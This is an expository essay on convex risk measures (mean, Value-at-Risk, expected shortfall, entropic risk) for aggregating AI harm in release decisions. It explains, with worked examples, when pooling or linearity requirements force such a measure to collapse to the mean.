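# When a Convex Risk Measure for AI Harm Reduces to the Mean, and What the Tail Loses

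## What does it mean to aggregate harm with a risk measure?

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Banks and insurers use risk measures to decide how much capital to hold against bad outcomes. Since the late 1990s, mathematicians have worked out which properties a risk measure can have and which of these are compatible. The simplest risk measure is the mean, or expected loss. Most others give extra weight to the tail, the rare outcomes with the largest losses.

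The same tools apply to AI systems. A widely used language model can cause frequent small harms and, much more rarely, very large ones, and the people who decide whether to release it often want one figure that covers both. Under some plausible requirements, the mean is the only possible risk measure, a result mathematicians call the "collapse to the mean". This matters because frequent small harms and a rare disaster can have the same mean, and they would then be rated as equally risky.

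### From an evaluation to a number

Suppose a laboratory has to decide whether to release a new assistant model. Its evaluators collect queries like those users will send, sample many answers to each, and count the harmful ones. This gives each query a harm probability, the chance that a sampled answer is harmful. The evaluators also give each query a severity, say 1 for an insulting reply and 10,000 for working instructions for a serious crime. Each deployment of the model, such as a customer-service agent or a coding tool, receives its own stream of queries, and the harms from a month of answers add up to a total that nobody knows in advance. The possible totals and their probabilities form the deployment's loss distribution. Whoever approves the release wants one number to compare with a limit, rather than several thousand harm probabilities.

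*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) summarises the harm probabilities p₁, …, pₙ of n queries in three ways. Worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities. Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose harm probability exceeds some threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance that one answer to each query yields at least one example of the behaviour, which for independently sampled answers is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The three measures can differ widely. If 100,000 queries each have a harm probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.00001, the behaviour frequency is zero at any higher threshold, and the aggregate risk is about 63%.

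All three concern only whether a behaviour occurs, regardless of severity. To weigh many small harms against a few large ones, an evaluator needs a rule that works on amounts of harm.

### A harm, its distribution, and doubt about the distribution

It is easy to run together three different things that such a rule might take as its input.

A harm X is a random variable that assigns an amount of harm to each way events could turn out, with larger values worse. Its loss distribution gives only the possible amounts and their probabilities, so the separate loss distributions of two harms don't determine the distribution of their total. For example, two deployments might each have a 2% chance of a harm of 100 next month. If the danger is a fault in the model they both run on, they fail together, and the total is 200 with probability 2%. If they fail independently, the probability of a total of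 200 is only 0.04%.

An evaluator who doesn't know which loss distribution applies can treat the distribution itself as random. For example, the model's safety filter might work as intended with probability 0.9, in which case severe harm never happens. With probability 0.1 the filter has a flaw, and the chance of a harm of 100 is 20%. Averaging the two cases by their probabilities gives a mixture, the loss distribution that results from first drawing one of the cases and then drawing a harm from it. Here the mixture is a 2% chance of a harm of 100, the same as for each deployment above.

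The evaluator can merge the two cases and compute the risk of the mixture, or compute the risk in each case separately and average the two numbers with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The two methods give the same result for the mean but usually not for other risk measures, and the relation an evaluator requires between the two results matters a good deal.

### The axioms

A risk measure assigns a number ρ(X) to the harm X. In most finance papers X is a gain, which reverses several signs. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, bring the theory to machine learning and state it for losses. The formulas below follow their convention.

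Two properties make ρ a risk measure in the first place. The first is that it is monotone:

if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).

An evaluator wants this because a model that does at least as much harm as another in all circumstances should not get the better score. The other basic property is cash-additivity, a name that comes from finance:

ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for every constant c.

This keeps the score in units of harm, so it can be compared with a limit that is also an amount of harm. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, interpret a bank's ρ(X) as the money it must add to a position to make the position acceptable. Similarly, if ρ(X) is above the limit L in a release decision, then ρ(X) − L is the amount of harm that developers would have to remove from every outcome before the model passes. Variance, an obvious candidate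 for measuring risk, has neither property, as Hamel (2018) points out in *Monetary Measures of Risk*. For example, adding a harm of 50 to every outcome leaves the variance unchanged.

Convexity on random variables is the requirement that

ρ(aX + (1 − a)Y) ≤ aρ(X) + (1 − a)ρ(Y) for every a between 0 and 1.

In finance, convexity is meant to keep a risk measure from penalizing diversification. For an evaluator, it means that the measured risk of dividing work between two systems is never higher than the average of the risks of using each one alone. Suppose a company sends half its traffic to each of two models, and harm is proportional to traffic. Each model has an independent 2% chance of a fault that would cause a harm of 100 at full traffic. With the traffic split, the total harm is 50 with probability 3.92% and 100 with probability 0.04%.

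Splitting the traffic this way blends two harms, which is different from mixing two loss distributions. To get the mixture, the company would toss a coin to pick one model and send it all the traffic. The harm would then be 100 with probability 2%, just as with either model alone. Both arrangements have a mean harm of 2, but the split makes the worst outcome fifty times less likely. Convexity on random variables applies to the split and places no direct condition on the coin toss.

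A convex risk measure is coherent if it also scales in proportion:

ρ(tX) = tρ(X) for every t ≥ 0.

Proportional scaling suits an evaluator who wants the ranking of models to stay the same when the severity scale changes from dollars to thousands of dollars. Together with convexity, it gives ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so the sum of the scores of separate deployments is an upper bound on the score of the whole. It is also the most disputable of the axioms. Föllmer and Weber note that if zero is the line for acceptability, a coherent measure keeps an acceptable position acceptable at any multiple of its size, which they find questionable. The same doubt applies to AI, since a fault that disables a thousand hospitals at once may well be more than a thousand times as bad as one that disables a single hospital.

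The last property is law invariance:

if X and Y have the same loss distribution, then ρ(X) = ρ(Y).

An evaluator has a practical reason to want a risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses, because testing usually provides only frequencies and severities. Fröhlich and Williamson describe the attitude behind such a measure as caring only about the distribution and not about the particular states in which a loss occurs. The drawback is that two harms with the same distribution get the same score, even if one occurs exactly when other systems are failing and the other does not.

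Most of this framework dates from *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which proposed four properties and called measures that have them "coherent". In the terms used above, the four are monotonicity, cash-additivity, proportional scaling and the rule that the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks. According to *Monetary Risk Measures* (Jia, Xia and Zhao, 2020), Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied, and separately Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin, argued in 2002 that risk may grow faster than the size of a position. They replaced the last two properties with convexity alone, which gave the broader class of convex risk measures.

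### Four measures on one loss distribution

Consider an invented deployment whose monthly harm is 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.08 and 100 with probability 0.02.

The mean is 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.8. It satisfies every axiom above.

Value-at-Risk (VaR) at level p is the smallest x such that the harm X is at most x with probability at least p. In the example the harm is at most 0 with probability 0.90 and at most 10 with probability 0.98, so VaR at 95% is 10. Banks have long used VaR as their standard measure, and Jia and colleagues list the two usual complaints about it. The first is that it depends on how probable large losses are but not on their size. If the severe harm were 10,000 instead of 100, the mean would rise to 200.8, while VaR at 95% would stay at 10. The second is that it can penalise diversification. Suppose two deployments each have a 4% chance of a harm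 of 100 and never fail in the same month. Each has a VaR at 95% of zero, but together they have an 8% chance of a harm of 100, so the VaR of the total is 100. This example shows that VaR is not convex, although it is monotone, cash-additive and law-invariant.

Expected shortfall (ES) at level p repairs this by averaging over the whole tail:

ESₚ(X) = 1/(1 − p) × ∫ VaRᵤ(X) du, with u running from p to 1.

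Expected shortfall (ES) at level p is the average harm over the worst fraction 1 − p of outcomes. Some papers call it conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) or average Value-at-Risk. In the example, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 2% with a harm of 100 and another 3% taken from those with a harm of 10, so ES at 95% is (0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10)/0.05 = 46.

ES counts only part of the outcomes at 10, and this step is easy to get wrong. Averaging all harms at or above VaR would give 2.8/0.10 = 28 here. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, showed that this average equals ES when the loss distribution is continuous but can violate coherence when single values have positive probability. Their definition includes only as much of the probability at such a value as is needed to fill the tail, and they proved that ES defined this way is coherent for every distribution with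 a finite expected loss. This matters for AI evaluations because severity scales tend to have only a few grades. The same definition makes ES change continuously with the level. In the example, VaR jumps from 10 to 100 as the level passes 98%, whereas ES rises from 46 at 95% to 95.7 at 97.9% and reaches 100 at 98%.

ES also equals the smallest value of c + E[(X − c)⁺]/(1 − p) over all numbers c, where (X − c)⁺ is the amount by which the harm exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. This form is useful in proofs. With c = 10 it gives 10 + 0.02 × 90/0.05, which is again 46. At level 0, ES is the mean, and as the level approaches 1, ES approaches the worst case.

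The entropic risk measure goes about things differently. It weights severe harms exponentially:

(1/g) log E[exp(gX)], where g > 0 sets the aversion to large harms.

The entropic risk measure approaches the mean as g goes to zero and the largest possible harm as g grows. In the example, it is 2.9 at g = 0.001, 4.2 at g = 0.01, 27.7 at g = 0.05 and 60.9 at g = 0.1. It is convex and law-invariant but not coherent, because doubling a harm can more than double its risk. At g = 0.05, doubling every harm in the example raises the measure from 27.7 to 121.8. The measure is infinite when the tail is so heavy that E[exp(gX)] is infinite, which can happen even when the mean is modest.

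ES and the entropic measure have more in common than their formulas suggest. Under mild regularity conditions, as Föllmer and Weber explain, any convex risk measure is a worst case over probability models:

ρ(X) = the largest value of E_Q[X] − α(Q) over probability models Q.

Here E_Q[X] is the expected harm if Q is the true model, and α(Q) is a penalty that grows as Q becomes less plausible. ES at 95% has no penalty, but Q can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 20. In the example, Q can assign a probability of 0.40 to the harm of 100 and 0.60 to the harm of 10, which gives an expected harm of 46. The entropic measure allows every Q, with a penalty of 1/g times its relative entropy, a standard measure of how far Q departs from the original probabilities. Someone who distrusts the probabilities from a test suite therefore has a reason to use a convex risk measure even if they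 are not especially worried about disasters.

### Convex order, and why the mean is a floor

To say that one harm is more spread out than another, mathematicians use the convex order. Liebrich (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on the Collapse to the Mean for Law-Invariant Functionals*, gives the standard definition: Y is above X in convex order if

E[u(X)] ≤ E[u(Y)] for every convex function u.

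Both u(x) = x and u(x) = −x are convex, so the two harms must have equal means. Nonlinear convex functions give more weight to extremes, and their expected values are at least as high for Y as for X. Liebrich builds on an equivalent tail condition, under which Y is above X exactly when the means are equal and the ES of Y is at least that of X at every level between 0 and 1.

Three harms can have the same mean of 2.8 but differ in how spread out they are. The least spread-out is a certain harm of 2.8. The second is a harm of 28 with probability 0.10 and zero otherwise, which comes from replacing the 10s and 100s in the example deployment with their probability-weighted average. The most spread-out is the harm from the deployment itself.

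| Monthly harm | Mean | VaR 95% | ES 95% | Entropic, g = 0.05 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 for certain | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 28 with probability 0.10 | 2.8 | 28 | 28 | 5.3 | 28 |
| 10 with probability 0.08, 100 with probability 0.02 | 2.8 | 10 | 46 | 27.7 | 100 |

ES, the entropic measure and the worst case all increase down the table, while the mean stays the same. VaR rises and then falls, so by that measure the deployment that can cause a harm of 100 looks safer than the one that can cause at most 28.

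Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues (2018), in *Law-invariant insurance pricing and its limitations*, prove that a convex and lower semicontinuous measure is law-invariant if and only if it respects the convex order, meaning that it never assigns a lower value to the more spread-out of two harms. Lower semicontinuity means that if a sequence of harms Xₙ converges to X, then ρ(X) is no larger than the limit inferior of the values ρ(Xₙ), so risk cannot jump upwards at the limit. The theorem also assumes a probability space on which a continuous random variable can be defined, which does not limit its use in practice.

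It follows that such a measure is never below the mean if it is normalised, meaning ρ(0) = 0. To see why, take independent harms X₁, X₂, … with the same loss distribution as X. Each has risk ρ(X) by law invariance, so the average of the first n has risk at most ρ(X) by convexity. As n grows, that average converges to the constant E[X] by the law of large numbers, and lower semicontinuity gives ρ(E[X]) ≤ ρ(X). Cash-additivity and normalisation give ρ(E[X]) = E[X], so ρ(X) ≥ E[X].

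Lower semicontinuity is a light assumption. *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean* (2020) remarks that, for convex law-invariant functionals on the standard spaces of random variables, fairly common continuity properties already imply it. Often it doesn't need to be checked. According to Föllmer and Weber, a convex risk measure that is finite for every harm with a finite mean, such as ES, is automatically continuous in the sense the argument requires.

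Monotonicity adds a ceiling to this floor, because no harm can have a higher risk than its worst case. A normalised convex law-invariant measure can therefore give the deployment in the last row of the table any score from 2.8 to 100. An evaluator could try to narrow this range by adding requirements, for example on how the risk of a mixture relates to the risks of its parts, or on how risk responds when exposure to an uncertain harm grows. Liebrich describes how mild conditions of this general sort can force a law-invariant measure to depend only on the expectation, sometimes without the person who chose them noticing. All three rows of the table would then get the same score. Which requirements have this effect, and would an evaluator have good reason to impose any of them?

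## When does combining loss distributions force a convex risk measure to be the mean?

A company that runs several deployments of one model will probably score each of them separately and then want a single figure for all its traffic. The simplest way to get that figure is to average the scores, weighting each by its deployment's share of the traffic. The average is a safe figure to report if it is never below the score of the pooled traffic:

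ρ(mixture of X and Y) ≤ aρ(X) + (1 − a)ρ(Y), where a is the weight of X in the mixture.

A law-invariant risk measure is convex on distributions if, for every pair of loss distributions and every weight, the risk of their mixture is at most the weighted average of their risks. The mean is the only convex law-invariant risk measure with this property, even though the property seems a modest requirement.

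### Blending harms and mixing distributions

Convexity on distributions resembles the convexity axiom for random variables, but it concerns mixing, where a coin picks one of two harms, and not blending, where the company bears part of each. Take two harms X and Y, and a coin B, independent of both, that equals 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten (2026), in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents*, write the two operations as

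blend: aX + (1 − a)Y

mixture: BX + (1 − B)Y.

The coin toss adds risk. For given values of X and Y, its expected result is aX + (1 − a)Y, so the mixture is the blend plus a fluctuation that averages zero. This puts the mixture above the blend in convex order, and any risk measure that respects that order is at least as high for the mixture as for the blend. Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, derives this inequality for ES and suggests calling it a principle of diversification.

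Variance is convex under blending but concave under mixing, as Wang and Wu (2022) point out in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*. They compare mixing to throwing a die to choose between two models. If the first model is chosen with probability a, the variance of the mixture is the weighted average of the two variances plus a(1 − a) times the squared difference between the two means, so it is never below that average.

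Acciaio and Svindland (2013), in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*, conclude that the usual argument for convexity does not carry over to mixtures of loss distributions, because choosing between two distributions by a coin toss does not diversify the risk.

### The theorem and its proof

Acciaio and Svindland also prove what follows if someone imposes convexity on distributions anyway. Their result, restated here for losses, concerns a function ρ defined on all harms with a finite mean. It may take the value +∞ but not −∞, and the probability space must be non-atomic, which means that it can carry a continuous random variable. (They also assume a technical regularity condition on the space.) Suppose that

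- ρ is law-invariant;
- ρ respects the convex order;
- ρ is lower semicontinuous, where Xₙ converges to X if E|Xₙ − X| goes to zero;
- ρ(c) = c for every certain harm c;
- ρ is convex on distributions.

Then ρ(X) = E[X] for every X. If cash-additivity replaces the condition ρ(c) = c, the conclusion becomes ρ(X) = ρ(0) + E[X]. The conditions do not include monotonicity or convexity on random variables. However, by the theorem of Bellini and colleagues, a law-invariant, lower semicontinuous measure that is convex on random variables respects the convex order. Therefore, a normalised, lower semicontinuous, law-invariant convex risk measure that is also convex on distributions is the expectation.

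The lower bound, which is the floor from the previous section, follows here from the convex order alone. By Jensen's inequality, the certain harm E[X] is below X in convex order, so ρ(X) ≥ ρ(E[X]) = E[X].

For the upper bound, let X take finitely many values x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities a₁, …, aₙ. Its loss distribution is then a mixture of n certain harms, with the probabilities as weights. Applying convexity on distributions repeatedly gives

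ρ(X) ≤ a₁ρ(x₁) + … + aₙρ(xₙ) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ = E[X].

The upper and lower bounds are equal, so ρ(X) = E[X] for every harm with finitely many values. For the deployment in the previous section, with a monthly harm of 0, 10 or 100, convexity on distributions gives the score an upper bound of 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.8, which is also its lower bound.

Semicontinuity extends the result to the remaining harms. For any X with a finite mean, there are harms Xₙ, each taking finitely many values, such that E|Xₙ − X| goes to zero. So ρ(X) ≤ lim inf ρ(Xₙ) = lim E[Xₙ] = E[X], and the lower bound gives equality.

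An evaluator with a finite severity scale doesn't need this last step, since harms on such a scale take finitely many values. The lower bound doesn't need semicontinuity in that case either, because, as Blier-Wong and colleagues note, every law-invariant convex risk measure on bounded harms respects the convex order if the probability space is non-atomic. So an evaluator who uses such a scale can't avoid the reduction to the mean by dropping a continuity condition.

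Dropping one of the other conditions allows measures other than the mean. The average harm over the *best* 95% of outcomes is law-invariant, monotone, cash-additive and convex on distributions, and it gives the example deployment a score of about 0.53. It is below the mean because it does not respect the convex order, and few people would want it as a measure of risk. A more useful exception is the expected value of a convex function of harm, which Wang and Wu cite as convex under blending and linear under mixing. It gives a harm c that is sure to occur the score u(c) instead of c, and a later section considers whether that drawback is acceptable. Wang and Wu show, without assuming monotonicity, that a scaled expected value is the only constant-additive function that is convex in both senses. Other properties can also force a risk measure to be the mean, and Liebrich names local linearity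 as one of them.

### Why the usual measures are concave on distributions

ES and the entropic measure are not the mean, so the theorem implies that neither is convex on distributions. Both are concave on distributions, so the average of the separate scores never overstates the risk of the pooled traffic.

Suppose deployment A is harmless, while a session with deployment B causes a harm of 100 with probability 0.10. Each carries half the traffic. ES at 95% is 0 for A and 100 for B, so the average of the scores is 50. A session drawn at random from the pooled traffic causes a harm of 100 with probability 0.05. These harms fill the worst 5% of outcomes exactly, so ES of the pooled traffic is 100, twice the average of the scores.

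The gap arises because separate and pooled scoring use different sessions. Separate scoring uses the worst 5% of A's sessions and the worst 5% of B's. The worst 5% of the pooled traffic consists entirely of B's sessions and makes up 10% of them. Tselishchev's proof uses a general form of this observation. The ES of a mixture is always a weighted average of the ES values of its parts, each computed at its own level, with the levels chosen so that the parts' tails together make up the mixture's tail. If the threshold for the worst 5% is the same in every part, pooling makes no difference.

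Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, give a quicker argument, based on the formula for ES as the smallest value of c + E[(X − c)⁺]/(1 − p) over c. For a fixed c, this expression is linear in the loss distribution, so its value for a mixture is the average of its values for the parts. The mixture must use the same c for both parts, but when ES is computed for each part separately, each can use the c that minimizes its own value. The average of the separate ES values is therefore never more than the ES of the mixture.

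The same reasoning covers a larger family. Blier-Wong and colleagues study measures of the form

the smallest value of m + E[ℓ(X − m)] over all numbers m,

where ℓ is a convex penalty on the part of the harm that m does not cover. The penalty x⁺/(1 − p) gives ES, and (exp(gx) − 1)/g gives the entropic measure. The penalty x + kx² gives the mean plus k times the variance, which is cash-additive but not monotone. All of these are concave on distributions, and Acciaio and Svindland reach the same conclusion for the three examples by a different method. The size of the gap varies. With g = 0.05, the entropic measure is 0 for A, 55.1 for B and 42.5 for the pooled traffic, against an average of 27.6.

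Tselishchev extends the result to spectral measures, which are weighted averages of ES at different levels. Acciaio and Svindland prove it for every lower semicontinuous, law-invariant convex risk measure that is additive for comonotone harms, meaning harms that rise and fall together. In their proof, X and Y have the required distributions and are comonotone, so the score of the blend is exactly the average of their two scores. The mixture is above the blend in convex order, so its score is at least that average.

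Concavity is not universal, though. Acciaio and Svindland construct coherent measures that are not concave on distributions, and these cannot be convex on distributions either, because they are not the mean. Their construction amounts to taking the larger of two spectral measures, which is something an evaluator might well do by running two tests and reporting the worse result. Let one test be ES at 50%, and let the other be 0.9 times the mean plus 0.1 times ES at 95%:

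| Harm in a session | ES 50% | 0.9 × mean + 0.1 × ES 95% | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment C: 10 with probability 0.50 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Deployment D: 100 with probability 0.05 | 10 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| C and D pooled in equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The pooled score of 10 is below the average of 12.25. If the evaluator instead pools a guaranteed harm of 0 with a guaranteed harm of 100, the pooled score is 100, above the average of 50. With a measure like this, the average of the separate scores can be higher or lower than the pooled score.

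Acciaio and Svindland show that one special case of concavity holds for all lower semicontinuous, law-invariant coherent measures. If a harmful deployment makes up a fraction a of the traffic and the rest is harmless, the pooled score is at least a times the harmful deployment's score, so the harmless traffic lowers the score by at most a fraction 1 − a.

### Two weaker rules for pooling

An evaluator who gives up on averaging might settle for a pass-or-fail rule under which two deployments that each meet a limit still meet it when pooled. This property is quasi-convexity on distributions, which means that the score of a mixture is at most the larger of the two scores. Frittelli, Maggis and Peri (2018), in *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function*, interpret it in terms of lotteries. If two loss distributions are acceptable at some level, so is a lottery between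 them.

They have a strong reason to prefer this weaker property. They work with all probability distributions on the real line, including those without a finite mean, and use a weaker notion of convergence than the theorem above. There, they prove that no lower semicontinuous function that is finite for at least one distribution can be both convex on distributions and cash-additive. This rules out even the mean. A gain of n² with probability 1/n, and nothing otherwise, converges to zero in their sense as n grows, while the expected harm, −n, falls without limit. Quasi-convexity does not create this conflict, and VaR, the entropic measure and the worst case are all quasi-convex. The entropic measure is also convex on random variables, so the pass-or-fail rule does not force a convex risk measure to be the mean.

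ES breaks even this rule. Suppose one deployment always causes a harm of 10, and another causes a harm of 100 with probability 0.005 and none otherwise. Both have a 95% ES of 10. If they carry equal shares of the traffic, the worst 5% of sessions in the pool are the 0.25% with a harm of 100 and another 4.75% with a harm of 10. The pool's ES is therefore (0.0025 × 100 + 0.0475 × 10)/0.05 = 14.5. With a limit of 12, each deployment would pass but the pool would fail, so approving deployments one at a time doesn't ensure that the pool stays within the limit.

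VaR is quasi-convex on distributions but not on random variables. Acciaio and Svindland prove that a measure that respects the convex order and is quasi-convex on distributions must also be quasi-convex on random variables, so VaR cannot respect the convex order. That is why it could rank the most spread-out harm in the earlier comparison below a milder one.

The averaging rule can also be weakened by applying it only to fair coin flips between deployments with the same mean harm. Blier-Wong and colleagues call this Equal-Mean Randomization. Within their family of measures, only the mean plus a non-negative multiple of the variance satisfies it, and adding monotonicity leaves only the mean. So the reduction to the mean does not depend on averaging deployments with very different mean harm. ES at 95% fails even this weaker rule. A certain harm of 5 and a harm of 50 with probability 0.10 both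 have a mean of 5, and their ES values average 27.5, but the ES of the equally pooled traffic is 50.

### Pooling, averaging and measuring in different orders

With A and B, an evaluator can combine the same data in at least four ways. The last column of the table shows the results if the harm were spread evenly, so that each deployment caused a harm of 100 with probability 0.05.

| Order of operations | A harmless, B harmful | Harm spread evenly |
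|---|---|---|
| Pool the traffic, then take ES at 95% | 100 | 100 |
| Take ES of each deployment, then average | 50 | 100 |
| Take the mean of each deployment, then ES of the two means | 10 | 5 |
| Take the mean of all the traffic | 5 | 5 |

Pooling first discards information about which deployment caused the harm. Both columns contain the same 5% of harmful sessions, so the result is 100 in each. This suits a limit on what may happen in any session, regardless of deployment, but it would not show the company that B's users face all the danger.

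Taking ES first and averaging afterwards is an example of what Righi (2018), in *A theory for combinations of risk measures*, calls a weighted risk measure. The average hides the fact that the worst sessions are all in B, because A's low score offsets B's high one. Concentrating the harm in B even halves the score here, which is perverse. And once 5% of B's sessions cause a harm of 100, the score no longer depends on how often B fails. B could cause that harm in every session and the average would still be 50. Righi also treats the worst case, the highest of the separate scores, which is 100 for A and B. For the two deployments in the pass-or-fail example, however, even the worst case would be 10, below the pooled figure of 14.5.

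If the evaluator takes the means first, ES applies only to differences between deployments. The means are 0 and 10, and since B has half the traffic, the worst 5% lies entirely in B, so ES is 10. This method ignores variation within each deployment. A harm of 100 in a tenth of B's sessions counts the same as a harm of 10 in every session, or a harm of 1,000,000 in one session out of 100,000. Unlike the average of the ES values, this figure rises when harm is concentrated in one deployment. The overall mean ignores both kinds of variation.

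Averaging ES values also has the weakness that the result depends on how finely the evaluator divides the traffic. With no division the result is 100, and dividing the traffic into A and B lowers it to 50. Suppose someone finds out which of B's queries lead to harm and makes them a separate category. Then 95% of the traffic is harmless, 5% causes a harm of 100 for certain, and the average is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is the mean, though the model is no safer. Under a concave measure, each further division lowers the average or leaves it the same, so a developer who can choose the categories can influence the score. This example also helps to explain the theorem. Convexity on distributions would guarantee that no division could understate the pooled risk. But the guarantee would have to hold for a division by outcome too, and the average score under that division is always the mean.

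In finance, a side payment can close part of the gap, but this remedy is hard to apply to harm. Blier-Wong and colleagues imagine two institutions that agree on a payment and then toss a fair coin to decide who takes which of two losses. For their family of measures, a suitable payment can bring the risk of the toss arbitrarily close to the average of the separate risks. If whoever receives A pays 50 to whoever receives B, each institution faces a loss of 50 with probability 0.55 and a gain of 50 otherwise, so ES at 95% falls from 100 to 50. Users of A cannot take over 50 units of injury from users of B, so the pooled ES stays at 100 unless money can compensate for the harm.

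### When the coin stands for ignorance

So far the coin has represented variation, since A and B both exist and a random session may fall in either. The same figures also describe a single new system whose safety filter may be flawed, if the system is equally likely to behave like A (the filter works) or like B (it doesn't). The loss distribution of the next session and the four numbers do not change, but some of the numbers now have a different meaning.

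The change matters most for ES of the means. If two deployments run side by side and sessions are independent, the average harm over 100,000 sessions split equally between them will be close to 5 per session. The figure of 10 describes B's users, not the company as a whole. If there is a single system of unknown type, the average over 100,000 sessions will be close to either 0 or 10. The figure of 10 then fairly summarizes the bad case for everyone, while the overall mean of 5 describes a result that will almost certainly not occur.

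Researchers who study decisions under unknown parameters often use this order of operations. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study repeated decisions in a system whose transition probabilities are uncertain. They calculate the expected return for each possible set of probabilities, then apply a risk measure to the results. This guards against ignorance of the probabilities, or epistemic risk. They contrast it with models that treat the probabilities as known and apply the risk measure to the outcomes, which guards against chance, or aleatoric risk. Chen and Xu (2026), in *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming*, describe a related method called Bayesian risk optimisation, which uses data to update the probabilities of the unknown parameters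 and then applies a risk measure across them. Both papers' methods would let an evaluator be cautious about a possible flaw while averaging over ordinary variation between sessions. That averaging is reasonable when harms are small and numerous, but it is a poor choice when a single session can cause a disaster.

It also matters whether an unknown parameter is drawn once or redrawn in every period, a distinction that Benyamine and colleagues make. If the filter's state were redrawn for each session, the average over 100,000 sessions would again be close to 5. The distinction can change even a plain expectation. In one of their examples, a process pays 1 per period until it stops, each payment counts half as much as the one before, and the unknown probability of continuing is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The expected total is 2 log 2, or about 1.39, if the probability stays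 fixed. If it is redrawn in every period, the expected total is 4/3, because long runs become less likely.

Under ignorance, the average of the ES values is also the score that the evaluator expects to report after a test that reveals whether the filter works. In the example, ES of the next session is 100 today and will be either 0 or 100 after the test, with an average of 50. If a measure is concave on distributions, the expected score after such a test is never higher than the score before it. Convexity on distributions would mean that the expected score is never lower, which is strange for a measure whose users are supposed to value testing. The mean is both concave and convex on distributions, so the test does not change its expected score.

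Concavity also makes a risk measure sensitive to small probabilities of extreme harm. Shapiro and Li consider adding a small probability e of an extreme harm k to a loss distribution. If the measure is coherent and concave on distributions, the new score is at least (1 − e) times the old score plus ek. Suppose a test suite finds no harm, but the evaluator allows a probability of 1 in 10,000 that an untested failure causes a harm of 1,000,000. The mean rises from 0 to 100 and ES at 95% from 0 to 2,000, while VaR at 95% stays at 0. Shapiro and Li treat this sensitivity as a lack of statistical robustness, though they mention that some authors consider it an advantage of ES. The sensitivity is welcome in principle to an evaluator worried about disasters, but the ES of 2,000 in this example comes entirely from a probability and a severity that no test has measured.

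## Which other requirements leave only the mean?

An evaluator who scores pooled traffic directly, instead of averaging the scores of separate deployments, does not need convexity on distributions. But other requirements restrict a law-invariant risk measure just as severely. If a convex measure assigns a fixed amount of risk per unit to even one uncertain harm, it must be the mean. It must also be the mean if separate reports on two deployments are enough to determine the risk of their total. If scoring in stages always gives the same result as scoring all at once, the measure must belong to the entropic family, whose only coherent members are the mean and the worst case.

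### A fixed rate for one uncertain harm

Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with the one it would replace. Let D be the harm from the new model minus the harm from the old one, so D is positive when the new model does worse. It seems fair that the result should not depend on which model counts as the baseline. Switching back should then score exactly the opposite of switching:

ρ(−D) = −ρ(D).

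Suppose the new model has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 100 that the old one would not cause, a 20% chance of preventing a harm of 10, and otherwise makes no difference. The mean is −1 for D and 1 for −D, as the rule requires. ES at 95% is 20 for D and 10 for −D, so by that measure switching in either direction adds risk.

A coherent measure satisfies ρ(tD) = tρ(D) for t ≥ 0. If it also obeys the baseline rule, the equation holds for every real t, so the measure is linear along D. Each extra unit of D then raises the measured risk by the same amount, and each unit removed lowers it by that amount. If a lower semicontinuous, law-invariant convex risk measure is linear in this way along even one non-constant D, it must be the mean.

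The result comes from insurance. Around 2000, S. S. Wang proposed pricing insurance contracts and financial derivatives by the same law-invariant rules. In an ideal financial market, an asset has the same price for buyers and sellers, and the price per unit does not depend on the quantity. According to *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean*, Castagnoli, Maccheroni and Marinacci showed in 2004 that this conflicts with law invariance. If a pricing rule for bounded payoffs is law-invariant, coherent and additive for comonotone payoffs, and it gives even one risky payoff the same buying and selling price, then it prices every payoff at its mean, which leaves an insurer no margin for risk. In 2005 Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin extended the result to every law-invariant convex risk measure on bounded payoffs that is linear along some non-constant payoff.

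Bellini and colleagues then dropped monotonicity and cash-additivity and allowed unbounded payoffs. For coherent measures, their result means that the spread ρ(Z) + ρ(−Z), the gap between the buying and selling prices, is either zero for every Z or positive for every nonconstant Z. In the comparison of the two models, the spread under ES is 30.

A later paper by the same four authors explains the result using copies of Z, which are harms with the same distribution as Z. If ρ is linear along Z, law invariance makes it linear along every copy. When Z has a nonzero mean, weighted sums of copies come arbitrarily close to any harm, so lower semicontinuity makes ρ linear everywhere. A linear measure multiplies the harm in each state of the world by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights differed, moving a harm from a low-weight state to an equally likely high-weight state would change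 the score without changing the distribution. Law invariance rules this out, so the weights must be equal, which gives the mean.

Convexity turned out to be unnecessary. Liebrich and Munari (2022), in *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean: Beyond convexity*, proved versions for several classes of non-convex measures, and Liebrich has since derived most of the known results from the convex order alone. For a normalised, cash-additive and lower semicontinuous measure that respects the convex order, he shows that these statements are equivalent:

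- ρ is the mean;
- there are a non-constant Z and a rate a such that ρ(tZ) = at for every real t;
- there is a non-constant Z with mean zero such that ρ(tZ) ≤ 0 for every t ≥ 0.

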